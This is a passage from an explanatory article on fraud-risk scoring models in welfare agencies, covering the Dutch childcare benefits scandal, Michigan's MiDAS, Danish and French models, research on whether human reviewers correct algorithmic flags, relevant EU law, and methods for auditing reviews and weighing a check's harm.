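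Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The agency counts the higher number of phone calls, 140 against 83, in the model's favour. Most of that difference comes from the housing files, where the comparison group was unsuitable. For childcare alone the figures are 96 and 77, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's advantage in reminders also disappears among the stopped claims, where 6 of 88 parents selected by the model got a reminder, compared with 6 of 53 in the comparison group.

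A bigger limit is that the agency sampled only stopped claims, 100 from each source, so the study can't show whether staff stopped the model's claims more often than others. If staff had stopped 39% of the model's claims and 10% of the others, the two samples could still have looked identical, with the same letters and the same missing reminders. The January 2024 count can't show the difference either, because it covers only the model's claims.

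Caseworkers don't seem to have followed a tougher procedure than usual for files the model selected, apart from adding the mark more often. But equal treatment after selection doesn't make up for unequal selection. If the model was six times as likely to select childcare recipients without Dutch nationality as those with it, and staff then stopped 39% of the selected claims in both groups, recipients without Dutch nationality were also six times as likely to lose the benefit this way. This could happen even if no caseworker was prejudiced. The study found no reference to nationality or other sensitive data in any of the 2,400 files, although a name can suggest someone's background.

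The two professors cautioned that staff may have been unnecessarily harsh towards every group, in which case a comparison between groups would not reveal it. They advised the agency to define "harshness" and study its causes, including work instructions, leadership, caseworkers' own biases and the mix of correct and incorrect claims that each caseworker sees.

### How an unanswered letter became a confirmed case

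As in the British housing benefit reviews, a missed letter could end up on record as a correct flag. A Dutch file could reach that point without anyone establishing that the claim was wrong:

1. The model selected the claim and a caseworker asked for documents.
2. The parent did not reply, or sent only some of them.
3. The caseworker stopped the benefit, usually without a separate reminder, and the agency could reclaim what it had already paid.
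4. The system recorded the outcome as "stopped", just as it did when a caseworker had found that someone wasn't entitled.
5. The stop counted towards the share of selections that led to a correction, and it could enter the training data as an example of an incorrect claim.
6. The repayment became a debt, which could raise the person's next risk score and, if it was large enough, trigger the label "intent or gross negligence".

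Staff lowered or stopped 63% of the selected childcare claims, which is the hit rate. If 88% of the stops followed a letter that did not get a full reply, as in the sample, about 9,000 claims were stopped this way. Without them, the hit rate would fall to 28%. For housing benefit, where the sample figure is 82%, the same calculation lowers the hit rate from 68% to 36%.

The true hit rates probably lie between these figures. Some people who didn't reply will have had no right to the benefit, and some stops had an obvious reason, such as a home that doesn't qualify for housing benefit, an example given in the 2023 letter to parliament. But even the lower figures may be too high, because staff also reduced some benefits after an incomplete reply.

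Many review outcomes weren't final. The agency set the definitive childcare award about 530 days after the review on average, and that award averaged €1,021 more than the caseworker's figure. Staff had stopped childcare benefit for at least 2,900 people who still received something for that year. Some of them may only have kept the money for the months before the stop, so this isn't a count of mistakes. A developer who copied the outcomes on the day of the review would have missed all of these changes.

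Recording non-replies separately, as British councils could do, would also have let the agency keep them out of the training data.

### What the parliamentary inquiry found

A parliamentary committee of inquiry published its report on Dutch anti-fraud policy, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the committee found that the technology was inadequate, the model lacked statistically relevant indicators, and nobody had corrected it for bias. It also found that the agency had violated people's rights to equal treatment and privacy and had spread unlawfully processed data and risk scores. In the committee's view, using the model led to unequal treatment and stigma.

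The file study doesn't contradict this, because the committee asked whether the whole system treated people fairly, while the agency compared one group of reviewed claims with another. The agency also couldn't measure stigma from its own records.

The government commissioned the accountants PwC to trace how the risk scores had spread. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), a screening team looked at the scores when it assessed signals of organised fraud, and in three cases they contributed to the decision to investigate. The agency also nominated 107 addresses for joint inspections with other authorities at least partly because of a risk score, and for 56 of those the score was the only reason. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. PwC found no sign that scores had left the agency, but staff hadn't kept a record of every internal request.

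Sharing the scores in this way invited the confusion between mistakes and fraud that the committee criticised.

### Compensation in 2026

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023, and about 69,600 did. After a first check, the government made a full assessment of what had happened in each year, during which parents could also tell their own stories. By 31 December 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and finished nearly all the assessments, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025* (2026).

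A recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, to cover material damages, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. The average award is about €40,400. The government has also cancelled €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies and paid off €215.8 million in arrears to private creditors.

In the full assessment, staff recognised about 14,740 parents who had not been recognised in the first check. They had more time and information, and they heard the parent's account. This suggests that a caseworker's conclusion depends heavily on the conditions of the review. But the later conclusions may be wrong too. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen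 onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognitions were mistaken, and the figure of 5,500 victims among the people selected by the model could also be too high. Recognition, like "fraud" in Rotterdam's data, is a label that staff applied under particular rules. The recognitions are evidence that the model's selections overlapped with the scandal, but they aren't a precise count of the people harmed by the reviews.

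Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a job or a home. By the end of 2025 only 3,348 had received it. Most choose to have their claim handled by SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which was finishing about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needs to finish at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). The junior minister has set up a task force to speed this up. In October the government also sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps, deadlines and support more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

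On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm that the children of one affected parent had suffered, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. On 3 December three members of parliament put questions to the junior minister about the ruling.

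## Testing whether human review corrects a flag

Försäkringskassan defended its unequal flags by saying that a human investigator always makes the final decision. Lighthouse Reports asked why, in that case, the agency had written a procedure for equal treatment. The agency answered only that doing so was "appropriate".

Other agencies make the same argument, and it can be right. If a caseworker opens a flagged file, finds nothing wrong and pays the full amount, the flag has done little damage. That outcome depends on five conditions:

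1. Nothing happens to the claimant before the review.
2. The caseworker judges the evidence independently of the flag.
3. The caseworker has the information, time and power to overrule the flag.
4. The rule that the caseworker applies is fair.
5. Being reviewed costs the claimant nothing.

Even if all five hold, the argument covers only people whose claims are correct. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women claim benefits, and 100 claims in each group contain a mistake. The agency checks 100 of the men and 200 of the women at random. Caseworkers who made no errors would find about 10 mistakes among the men and 20 among the women, so about twice as many women as men would have to repay money. Review can't correct this, because nobody checks the files of the other 900 men.

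### Before anyone opens the file

A flag often delays payment, as it did for Swedish parents and for new Dutch claims. An agency can argue that any manual check takes time, however it chose the claim. It can also keep paying during the check, as the Dutch agency sometimes did. That protects people with correct claims, but people who turn out not to be entitled build up a larger debt.

The flag can also decide what kind of check someone gets. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Swedish agency automatically sent the applicants with the highest scores to "control investigations", which are meant for cases where officials suspect intent. The model's data did not distinguish intentional from unintentional mistakes, so these parents were under suspicion of cheating before a caseworker had looked at their applications.

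### Michigan's fraud findings with and without investigators

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that often ran without it. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*).

MiDAS looked for differences between the wages claimants reported and the wages employers reported. Employers reported quarterly, so the system spread each person's earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 every week. If she had truthfully reported no earnings for the last seven weeks, the system would treat those reports as false.

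MiDAS then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and gave them ten days to answer. The agency sent no letter or email about it. Since the system searched six years back, many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to look at their accounts. If someone didn't answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud and the agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to 400%.

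The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and overturned 93%, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Gilman also says the agency did this review, but quotes a federal court that credited the state's Auditor General with it.

The 93% comes from the first batch. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures for people who had not appealed.

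| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings. In most of the reversed cases, the person had still received too much money but had not intended fraud.

The table partly supports the agencies' argument, since findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator was involved. Part of the difference may come from which cases the agency referred to staff, because it didn't choose them at random. The 44% error rate with an investigator involved is also still very high for accusations of fraud.

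One reason was that the investigators relied on the same faulty figures as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, that 72% of the reversals involved wages it had originally averaged. A reviewer who takes the averaged wage as fact will agree with the computer, however carefully she reads the file. She needs a second source, such as the employer's weekly payroll.

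### Do officials follow the machine?

People sometimes follow a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

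It's less clear that this happens to professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, some of whom had to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

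Officials may instead follow advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow either one if it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, mostly did not reproduce this effect. The scandal may have made them more careful.

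In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock policing system. These officers, too, trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers could correct a bad recommendation that seemed wrong to them, but they would also reject a good one that contradicted a prejudice.

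In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers filter out discrimination. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained two kinds of model on the results, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality as inputs and a "fair" one that did not.

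The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. Participants earned more if the person they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally often. Neither influenced them strongly, since even an applicant whose overall grade was two points better was chosen only about 55% of the time. But the models still changed who benefited. Without a model, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Their own preferences mattered as much with a model as without one.

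This result counts against the claim that a reviewer will notice and remove a model's bias, especially since these reviewers had received a warning. It is weaker evidence about reviews of benefit cases, because the participants never met the applicants, had no file to investigate and could lose only a few euros by choosing badly.

### When staff do better with a score

Child protection provides the strongest evidence for the agencies' side. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in an American county. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30%. For a random set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years.

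The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in that group, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. They sent investigators more often to children who later turned out to be at risk and less often to children in better health, but did not simply follow the scores. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups halved, but this result was not statistically significant.

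Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They modelled that comparison because the law and the setting ruled out a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions. They think the score freed staff from searching through a family's history, so staff paid more attention to the current allegation.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

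In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how caseworkers use risk scores by reading verbatim transcripts of their conversations. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's past. We can't tell from the transcripts alone whether this was good judgement or a convenient excuse.

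These trials show that people can improve on an algorithm, but human review came earlier in them than it does in most benefit checks. The social workers saw the score before anyone contacted the family, and could decide against an investigation. They also had information the model lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. At a benefits agency, the score usually starts the investigation, and the caseworker's job is to find out whether something is wrong. An agency could add an earlier review by letting staff read a flagged file and drop it before they write to the claimant.

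Grimon and Mills could also count hospital admissions, which the social workers did not control, whereas a benefits agency usually counts its own caseworkers' findings. If those caseworkers follow wrong flags, the model's hit rate goes up.

### What a reviewer needs in order to say no

Dutch staff knew that a childcare claim had a high score but not why, so they couldn't assess the reasons for it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, reports an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased. Selten and colleagues found that explanations made no difference to police officers' trust. The two results are compatible, because someone may understand an algorithm better without trusting it more or less. An agency therefore can't assume that showing caseworkers the reasons for a flag will improve their decisions.

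Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews complained that they got no such feedback, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In benefits, a later check may expose a claim that a caseworker wrongly cleared, but if she wrongly stops a claim and the claimant gives up, she will probably never find out.

Time matters because agreeing with a flag is often less work than disagreeing. If a caseworker can close a file as "stopped, no reply" with one click but has to write a justification to clear it, the extra work discourages her from overruling the flag. Similar extra effort discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment.

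Reviewers with plenty of power can also use it badly. Walter cites research in which American judges often overruled an algorithm's recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. If they had followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss to public safety. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. So whether staff overrule the right flags matters more than how often they overrule the model.

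### Small reviewing errors when fraud is rare

Even careful staff will confirm some wrong flags, and the share of their findings that are wrong depends on the base rate. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, a model flags 160 irregular claims and 980 correct ones. If caseworkers recognise all the irregular claims but wrongly find fault with 5% of the correct ones, they produce 49 wrong findings, which is 23% of all their findings.

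At a base rate of 20%, the same staff would review 1,600 irregular claims and 800 correct ones. They would make 40 wrong findings, about 2% of the total. An agency that moves its reviewers from a benefit with many errors to one with few should expect a much larger share of their findings to be wrong, even if the reviewers are just as good.

Review also preserves the gap between groups. At the Swedish ratio of 1.7, a model might select 300 men and 510 women with correct applications. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of each group, 15 men and about 26 women lose money they were owed, which is about the same ratio. For equal numbers of men and women to lose money, caseworkers would have to wrongly refuse only 2.9% of the women, and nothing in the procedure gives them a reason to be more careful with women.

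### Fair rules and free reviews

A caseworker can apply a rule correctly and still do harm, as Dutch staff did with the strict rule on parents' own contributions. Although the agency can fairly say that the rule applied to everybody, the flag determined whose breaches came to light, which is a large advantage for people the model does not flag. This unequal selection matters more when the rule is harsher.

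A review also burdens the claimant, who has to find documents and may have to wait for money. Whether that burden is justified depends on what the check achieves.

The Swedish argument therefore holds only for checks in which the agency keeps paying, asks the claimant for little, uses evidence that the model did not use, and applies a proportionate rule. A request for one pay slip can meet these conditions, but a home visit or a suspended payment can't.

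### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to such problems by requiring a human to oversee the algorithm. In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 of these policies and argued that they have two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. The policies also make the system seem safe, which lets agencies keep using faulty algorithms and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

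Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The child protection trials are a partial answer, since staff who were given a score made better decisions. But they also meet Green's demand, because researchers tested the combination of people and algorithm before recommending it. Welfare agencies have mostly pointed to the presence of a caseworker as evidence that human review works. The Dutch file study examined what caseworkers did, but it appeared five years after the agency last ran the model.

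### What the law requires of the reviewer

The argument that a human always decides is also a legal defence. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits, with limited exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Dutch law makes an exception for some automated decisions that don't involve profiling, but none for decisions based solely on profiling.

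Having a person sign off on an automated decision doesn't exempt it from Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities require meaningful human intervention, which means a review by someone with the information, time and power to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a decision isn't automated because a formal step follows the calculation. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the chance that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

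Benefits are different because the score usually determines who is checked, and the caseworker then looks at other evidence. But if staff confirm nearly every flag, or stop payment on a flagged claim whenever a letter goes unanswered, a claimant could argue that staff draw strongly on the score. How often staff overrule the score, and on what evidence, therefore matters in court as well as in an audit.

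The Dutch data protection authority addressed this in advice to the government in October 2024. It concluded that risk selection isn't a fully automated decision if an agency uses it only to decide which files staff will handle. The agency needs no special legislation for it if it meets five conditions, listed in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry:

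1. The agency investigates the risk of discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
2. It tests for discrimination periodically.
3. Any legal effects begin only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. If a decision follows, the person can know about the selection.

The fourth condition poses the most difficulty for the Swedish argument, because a long wait for money may well be a significant effect. When the Hague court struck down the Dutch profiling system SyRI in 2020, it held that a risk report could in itself significantly affect someone's private life.

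Researchers then asked Dutch agencies how they met the conditions. In its letter of 12 June 2026, the ministry reports that an employee always deals with the substance of a selected file before the agency takes any decision, and concludes that there is always meaningful human intervention. The study can't support that conclusion because the researchers relied on what agencies said about themselves, and the ministry itself warns that the limited design rules out general conclusions. According to NPD, some agencies were still working out which of their tools counted as risk selection.

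Many of the agencies also told the researchers that selecting a file does not change how an employee handles its content. The Dutch file study gives some reason to doubt this, because staff who had stopped a benefit marked the person for future manual review more often if the model had selected the claim.

The agencies did not meet the fifth condition. They acknowledged that their decisions do not mention the role of risk selection, although some were working on changing this. NPD points out that the information could range from a detailed explanation of the individual case to a reference to a privacy statement. Such a reference would hardly help a claimant who wants to object. She needs to know that a model selected her, and why, so that she can argue that the caseworker relied on it too heavily.

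The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. An agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

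The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some agencies may argue that a model that only picks files for review does not assess eligibility, and very simple selection rules may not count as AI. The Dutch government is helping to develop a separate standard for testing bias in profiling algorithms that fall outside the Act.

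Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight. The AI Act requires competent overseers, but neither law sets a maximum error rate for them. An agency could train its staff and let them reject flags, yet still not know whether they do so when they should.

### Auditing the review

In a blind review, an auditor takes, for example, 400 flagged files and 400 random ones, removes the scores and mixes them. Without the random files, reviewers would know that every file had been flagged. Two caseworkers judge each flagged file separately. One, chosen at random, is told that the model flagged it, and the other is not. If the caseworkers who know about the flag find fault with 40% of the files and the others with 30%, knowing about the flag is making caseworkers more likely to find fault.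 With 400 files, the margin of error on that difference is at most about 7 percentage points. The auditor should use closed cases, so that no claimant has to wait for the result.

Both caseworkers may still make the same mistake if the file contains false information. In Michigan, two people reading the same averaged wages would probably have agreed. The auditor therefore has to get fresh evidence for some of the files, such as weekly payroll records.

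The auditor can also plant wrong flags by marking files known to be correct as flagged. If staff clear all 50 planted files, their true error rate could still be as high as 6%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of files. In the example with a 2% base rate, that would mean about 59 wrong findings beside the 160 right ones. With 300 planted files and no mistakes, the upper limit is 1%, or about 10 wrong findings.

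The rate at which staff overrule the model is hard to interpret by itself. Staff who clear 70% of flags may be reviewing carefully, or the model may be so inaccurate that they should be clearing 90%. The blind reviews provide a comparison. If blind reviewers clear 65 of 100 flagged files and the ordinary process cleared only 40, about 25 findings lacked enough evidence.

An auditor should also break down the rates by caseworker, score and the claimant's background. If staff clear a smaller share of the wrong flags on migrants than on other claimants, they may be following the model selectively. The auditor should also compare the number of clicks, forms and approvals needed to clear a file with the number needed to confirm a flag.

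Agencies with a fixed cut-off can also compare claims on either side of it. With a cut-off of 0.56, claims scoring 0.55 and 0.57 carry nearly the same risk. The auditor has staff check a random set of claims from just below the cut-off in the same way. If they find something wrong in 12% of those claims and in 25% of the flagged claims just above it, the flag is a more likely explanation for the difference than a sudden jump in risk.

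**Objections.** The auditor counts how many people objected, how many succeeded and how long the process took. A high success rate suggests that the first review was poor, but a low number of objections doesn't suggest it was good. In Michigan, appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency later reviewed the other 62,784 and reversed about 70%. An auditor should therefore reopen a random sample of decisions that nobody objected to.

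For each confirmed flag, the auditor records whether the reviewer relied on a document, a statement from the claimant, a third party's record, or only the lack of a reply. By the earlier estimate, in more than half of the cases where staff lowered or stopped a Dutch childcare claim, they stopped it after sending a letter that did not get a full reply.

The agency should then try to reach a random sample of the people who did not reply by another route, such as a phone call or a visit, and restore the benefit of anyone who was entitled to it. If 30 of 100 were entitled, about 30% of the findings based on a missing reply were wrong. The agency should separately count the people it cannot reach and, as with the random sample, publish the result both ways.

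## Deciding whether an investigation is worth its harm

An investigation can leave a claimant who did nothing wrong worse off, even if a careful caseworker clears her. That harm doesn't appear in the agency's budget, so an agency that counts only its own costs will investigate too often.

### What a check does to people who did nothing wrong

The delay can last from a day to most of a year. Half of the requests that the British advances model flags and staff then approve are delayed by a day or less. But *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) describes Universal Credit claimants who lost their payments for months after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) flagged them as a high fraud risk. The MP Kate Osamor told a parliamentary debate that 29 constituents had contacted her about such suspensions, the longest of which had lasted 11 months. We don't know how many of the 29 were entitled to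 the money all along, and people who contact their MP probably include some of the worst cases. Still, someone who is cleared and repaid in full after 11 months may have fallen behind with the rent.

Checks can also intrude on people's private lives. In Rotterdam, home visitors counted toothbrushes. An official in Aalborg, Denmark, told Amnesty International that staff search Facebook and Instagram for signs that a child's parents live together, and keep screenshots for a possible interview. In Vejen, another Danish municipality, officials concluded from a woman's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and demanded DKK 12,500 (about €1,650). The national appeals board overturned the decision because it did not consider the relationship marriage-like.

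People who have never been investigated can still fear fraud checks. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of its Danish research, quotes one person who compared the threat of a fraud investigation to having a gun pointed at them. Disabled people in Amnesty's focus groups said that others were afraid to post photographs of themselves and their friends. These accounts come from a small number of people, most of whom Amnesty found through advocacy organisations. Amnesty had trouble finding anyone willing to describe an investigation, which it attributes to fear of the authorities. The interviews are therefore better evidence about living under the system than about being wrongly flagged, and they can't be used to estimate how common the fear is.

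Repeat checks can do more harm than the first one. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) follows a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. The DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 ended the next July with a demand for nearly £2,000. She attempted suicide because of the distress it caused, and the department was told. It opened a second review within three months, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and began a third in November, again too early. A complaints body upheld two of her complaints, and the department has now promised to stop reviewing her.

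This is one case, and nothing in the article suggests that a model chose her. But it shows that a minimum gap between reviews only protects claimants if the software that selects cases enforces it. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these reviews, and found reason to doubt that the process can stay fair as the programme grows to cover millions of people. Interviews like these can identify what goes wrong, but measuring how often it happens would require a survey of cleared claimants.

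### Denmark's models for single people and people abroad

Denmark pays a higher child allowance and a higher pension to people who live alone. Its benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, also worries that some recipients have moved abroad without telling it. Registers are bad at recording who lives alone and who has moved abroad, so the authority uses models. Amnesty International obtained partly redacted documents on four of these models.

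"Really Single" looks for people whose household is unusual for someone who claims to be single. It uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points. Someone with a rare combination of characteristics is separated from everyone else after only a few splits and gets a high score. The inputs include the size of the home, the number of rooms, how long the person has lived in the area and whom they used to live with. According to GIJN, the housing inputs weigh heavily.

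This method doesn't learn from past investigations, so it avoids the problems with labels that affected Rotterdam. But the score measures only how unusual a household is. The authority would have to check a random sample to find out whether unusual households are more likely to hide a partner. Amnesty warns that the model may pick out large families and homes shared by several generations, which are common among migrants.

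"Model Abroad" scores how strong a person's ties to other countries are compared with those of other recipients. Its inputs include citizenship, trips in and out of Denmark, property and bank accounts. According to the authority's documents, these ties narrow the search rather than directly identify potential fraud. People with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) get priority. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination. Ties abroad are relevant to whether someone has moved abroad, but that doesn't explain why ties to Turkey should count for more than the same ties to Germany.

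The third model is used to find parents who took a sham job to qualify for parental leave pay. Staff trained it on about 30 known fraud cases. The rule of thumb is ten cases per input, so 30 cases would support three inputs, but this model has at least nine.

After Amnesty asked for evidence that the models work, the authority supplied figures for 2023.

| Model | Cases requested | Cases opened | Benefit stopped or reduced | Share of opened cases |
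|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46% |
| Model Abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10% |
| Parental leave checks | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35% |

The last column is approximate, because a case opened in one year may end in the next. On these figures, about 600 of the 850 opened cases, or seven in ten, led to no reduction. Staff review was a useful safeguard, since staff looked at all 1,414 cases and dropped 564 before starting an investigation.

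The authority judges its models by the share of cases that staff consider worth opening. Model Abroad scores 69% and Really Single 71%, yet cases from Really Single were more than four times as likely to end in a reduction. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which model to keep.

Officials also disagree about the models. A member of the authority's control team said the team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models, and would like more cases from the models. Danish law requires the team to take up every case that neighbours and other authorities report. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said that most cases from the models involve no fraud, and that the people who built the models had not worked with cases. Model Abroad's results in the table support the Copenhagen official's claim about fraud, but Really Single does considerably better.

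Udbetaling Danmark replied to Amnesty that its checks are lawful and proportionate, and that a caseworker reviews every case before the authority acts. It also said it had used evaluation metrics while developing a model but had not documented them. It refused a joint audit because the data were sensitive and the details might help fraudsters. It has no demographic data on the people its models rate as high-risk, and it overwrites the lists of those people. So nobody, including the authority, can calculate how wrong flags are distributed across demographic groups.

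### France's family benefits model

France has published more than Denmark about how its model works, but its scoring still faces a legal challenge. In October 2024, groups including Amnesty International France and the digital rights organisation La Quadrature du Net took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, arguing that its scoring discriminates against single parents, disabled people and people living in poverty. The case was still open when CNAF introduced its rebuilt model in January 2026.

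The new model addresses some of the complaints about secrecy, since anyone can look up how much each characteristic raises the odds. But the organisations want a ban on the scoring itself, so publishing the factors doesn't meet their demand. Many of the factors also follow from how the benefits work. A household that receives an in-work supplement has to report changing wages, which gives it more chances to make a mistake, and it is also likely to have a low income. CNAF can accurately describe this as targeting complicated claims, and the organisations can accurately describe it as targeting the poor.

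CNAF's model predicts only overpayments, although French inspectors also find money owed to claimants. A model that also predicted underpayments would send some of those inspectors to households that gain from a check.

### When a check is worth making

An agency can weigh these harms against the money with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a claim is irregular, C the cost of the check, R the sum that a successful check recovers or saves, and H the harm to a person who is checked and has done nothing wrong. The average gain from one check is then:

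gain = pR − (1 − p)H − C

Setting this above zero and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (C + H) / (R + H)

With invented figures of €2,000 for R, €300 for C and €500 for H, the threshold is 800 / 2,500, or 32%. An agency that ignores the harm would use 300 / 2,000, or 15%.

If the agency checks 100 claims between the two thresholds, each with a 20% chance of being irregular, it spends €30,000 and recovers €40,000, so its accounts show a gain of €10,000. But the 80 people with correct claims each suffer €500 of harm, €40,000 in all, which leaves a net loss of €30,000.

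The higher-risk French household from the earlier example, at about 31%, also falls between the thresholds. With these invented costs, counting harm would change an agency's decision from checking the household to not checking it.

The rule applies to each claim, so an average hit rate can mislead. Even if 40% of a model's flags are right, hundreds of flagged claims near the cut-off may have only a 10% risk, and checking those claims would break the rule. The agency also has to correct the scores to real probabilities before applying the rule, since an uncorrected score like Amsterdam's 0.56 can mean a risk of only 9%.

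R and C are fairly easy to estimate. R should be the money the agency keeps after objections and unpaid debts, and C should include the cost of handling objections. H is harder to estimate, but an agency could ask cleared claimants how long they waited, what they borrowed and how the check affected them. Official compensation is a rough reference point. The Dutch government pays parents €500 for every half-year their problems lasted, and the Bristol woman was awarded £250 and then £100. These sums compensate for official failures and may well be too low to reflect the actual harm.

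If nobody can agree on H, the agency can calculate how large it would have to be to make the check a bad idea:

break-even harm = (pR − C) / (1 − p)

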